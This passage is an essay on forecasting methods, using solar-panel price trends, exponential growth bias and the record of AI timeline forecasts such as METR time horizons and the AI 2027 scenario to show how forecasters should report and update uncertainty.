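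Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how to report the uncertainty in a projection. Prices had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, to $0.82 per watt in 2013, and at that rate would reach about 14 cents by 2030. They gave a probability of roughly 5% that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. This helps answer sceptics who ask how anyone can know that a trend will continue. Trends sometimes broke in their data, and the measured errors include those breaks, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

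The 2017 study compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. When they agree, that is therefore only weak evidence that either is right. The same may be true when AI forecasts based on time agree with those based on computing power, since computing power has grown over time.

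All these results concern unit costs, which people can measure fairly accurately. Starting a forecast from the latest value works well for prices but is risky for time horizons, because their newest values are the least certain.

### Why intuition underestimates compounding

In a 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to intuitively continue exponentially growing series shown as numbers or graphs. Their estimates were far too low. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help. Psychologists and economists have since found the same tendency, called exponential growth bias, in people's judgements about savings, debt and epidemics.

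A 12-hour time horizon that grows sevenfold in a year reaches 84 hours, a gain of 72. Someone who expects another gain of 72 hours the next year would predict 156 hours, but another year of sevenfold growth gives 588. Forecasters can avoid this error by writing down the number of doublings before they estimate the horizon.

The bias can explain why people who judge by feel are surprised by AI progress. It doesn't explain why Cotra thought her forecast was too low, because she calculated with doubling times and was unsure which one to use. The bias also doesn't show that a trend will continue, since a person can underestimate what sevenfold growth would produce and still be right to doubt that it will happen.

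### The record of AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Good forecasters sometimes give low odds to an event that then happens, but both groups would have had to be unlucky here.

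Other forecasts were too fast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that the 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. He still estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. His forecast for 2026 was too slow. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, while METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The low end of METR's range is 1.3, the same as the high end of Greenblatt's.

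The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. An event forecast for 24 months ahead would arrive after 37 months at the first rate and 32 at the second.

A verdict on a short-term forecast can change quickly. A commenter on a thread by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the 80% horizon would reach 4 hours by the end of 2025 on the scenario's super-exponential curve, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes by August. The commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how a model eight times better than GPT-5 would appear that year. No such model appeared in 2025, but Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in April 2026. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the milestone took 12 months instead of about 9, or 75%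 of the predicted pace.

In November 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters again moved their dates earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could automate all AI research, went from about 2030 to 2027. The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland writes that if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Benchmark scores have run behind the scenario, but both can be true because a scenario can overestimate how quickly AI systems become more capable while underestimating how much they help researchers.

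Three years is a large change to base largely on one study, especially when METR itself would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3. In one earlier change, Lifland moved his forecast for a related milestone, the superhuman coder, by more than two years in the other direction after his team corrected its old model. Changes of this size suggest that his uncertainty at any given time should span several years.

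Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to benchmark trends and other measures accelerating as they did. Such a surprise is evidence against the model that produced the 4%, as well as a reason to change the forecast date. For example, a forecaster might have 90% confidence in a model that gives an event a 4% chance and 10% confidence in a rival model that gives it a 40% chance. After the event, the models have weights of 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the rival is slightly more likely.

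Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, while the AI Futures forecasters all think it likely. The outcome at the end of 2027 will barely distinguish these views. If the system arrives, someone who predicted it with 60% probability will have given it only 1.3 times the probability that someone at 45% did. Predictions for intermediate steps, such as the 80% horizon on real research tasks in each quarter, would show much sooner whose model is more accurate.
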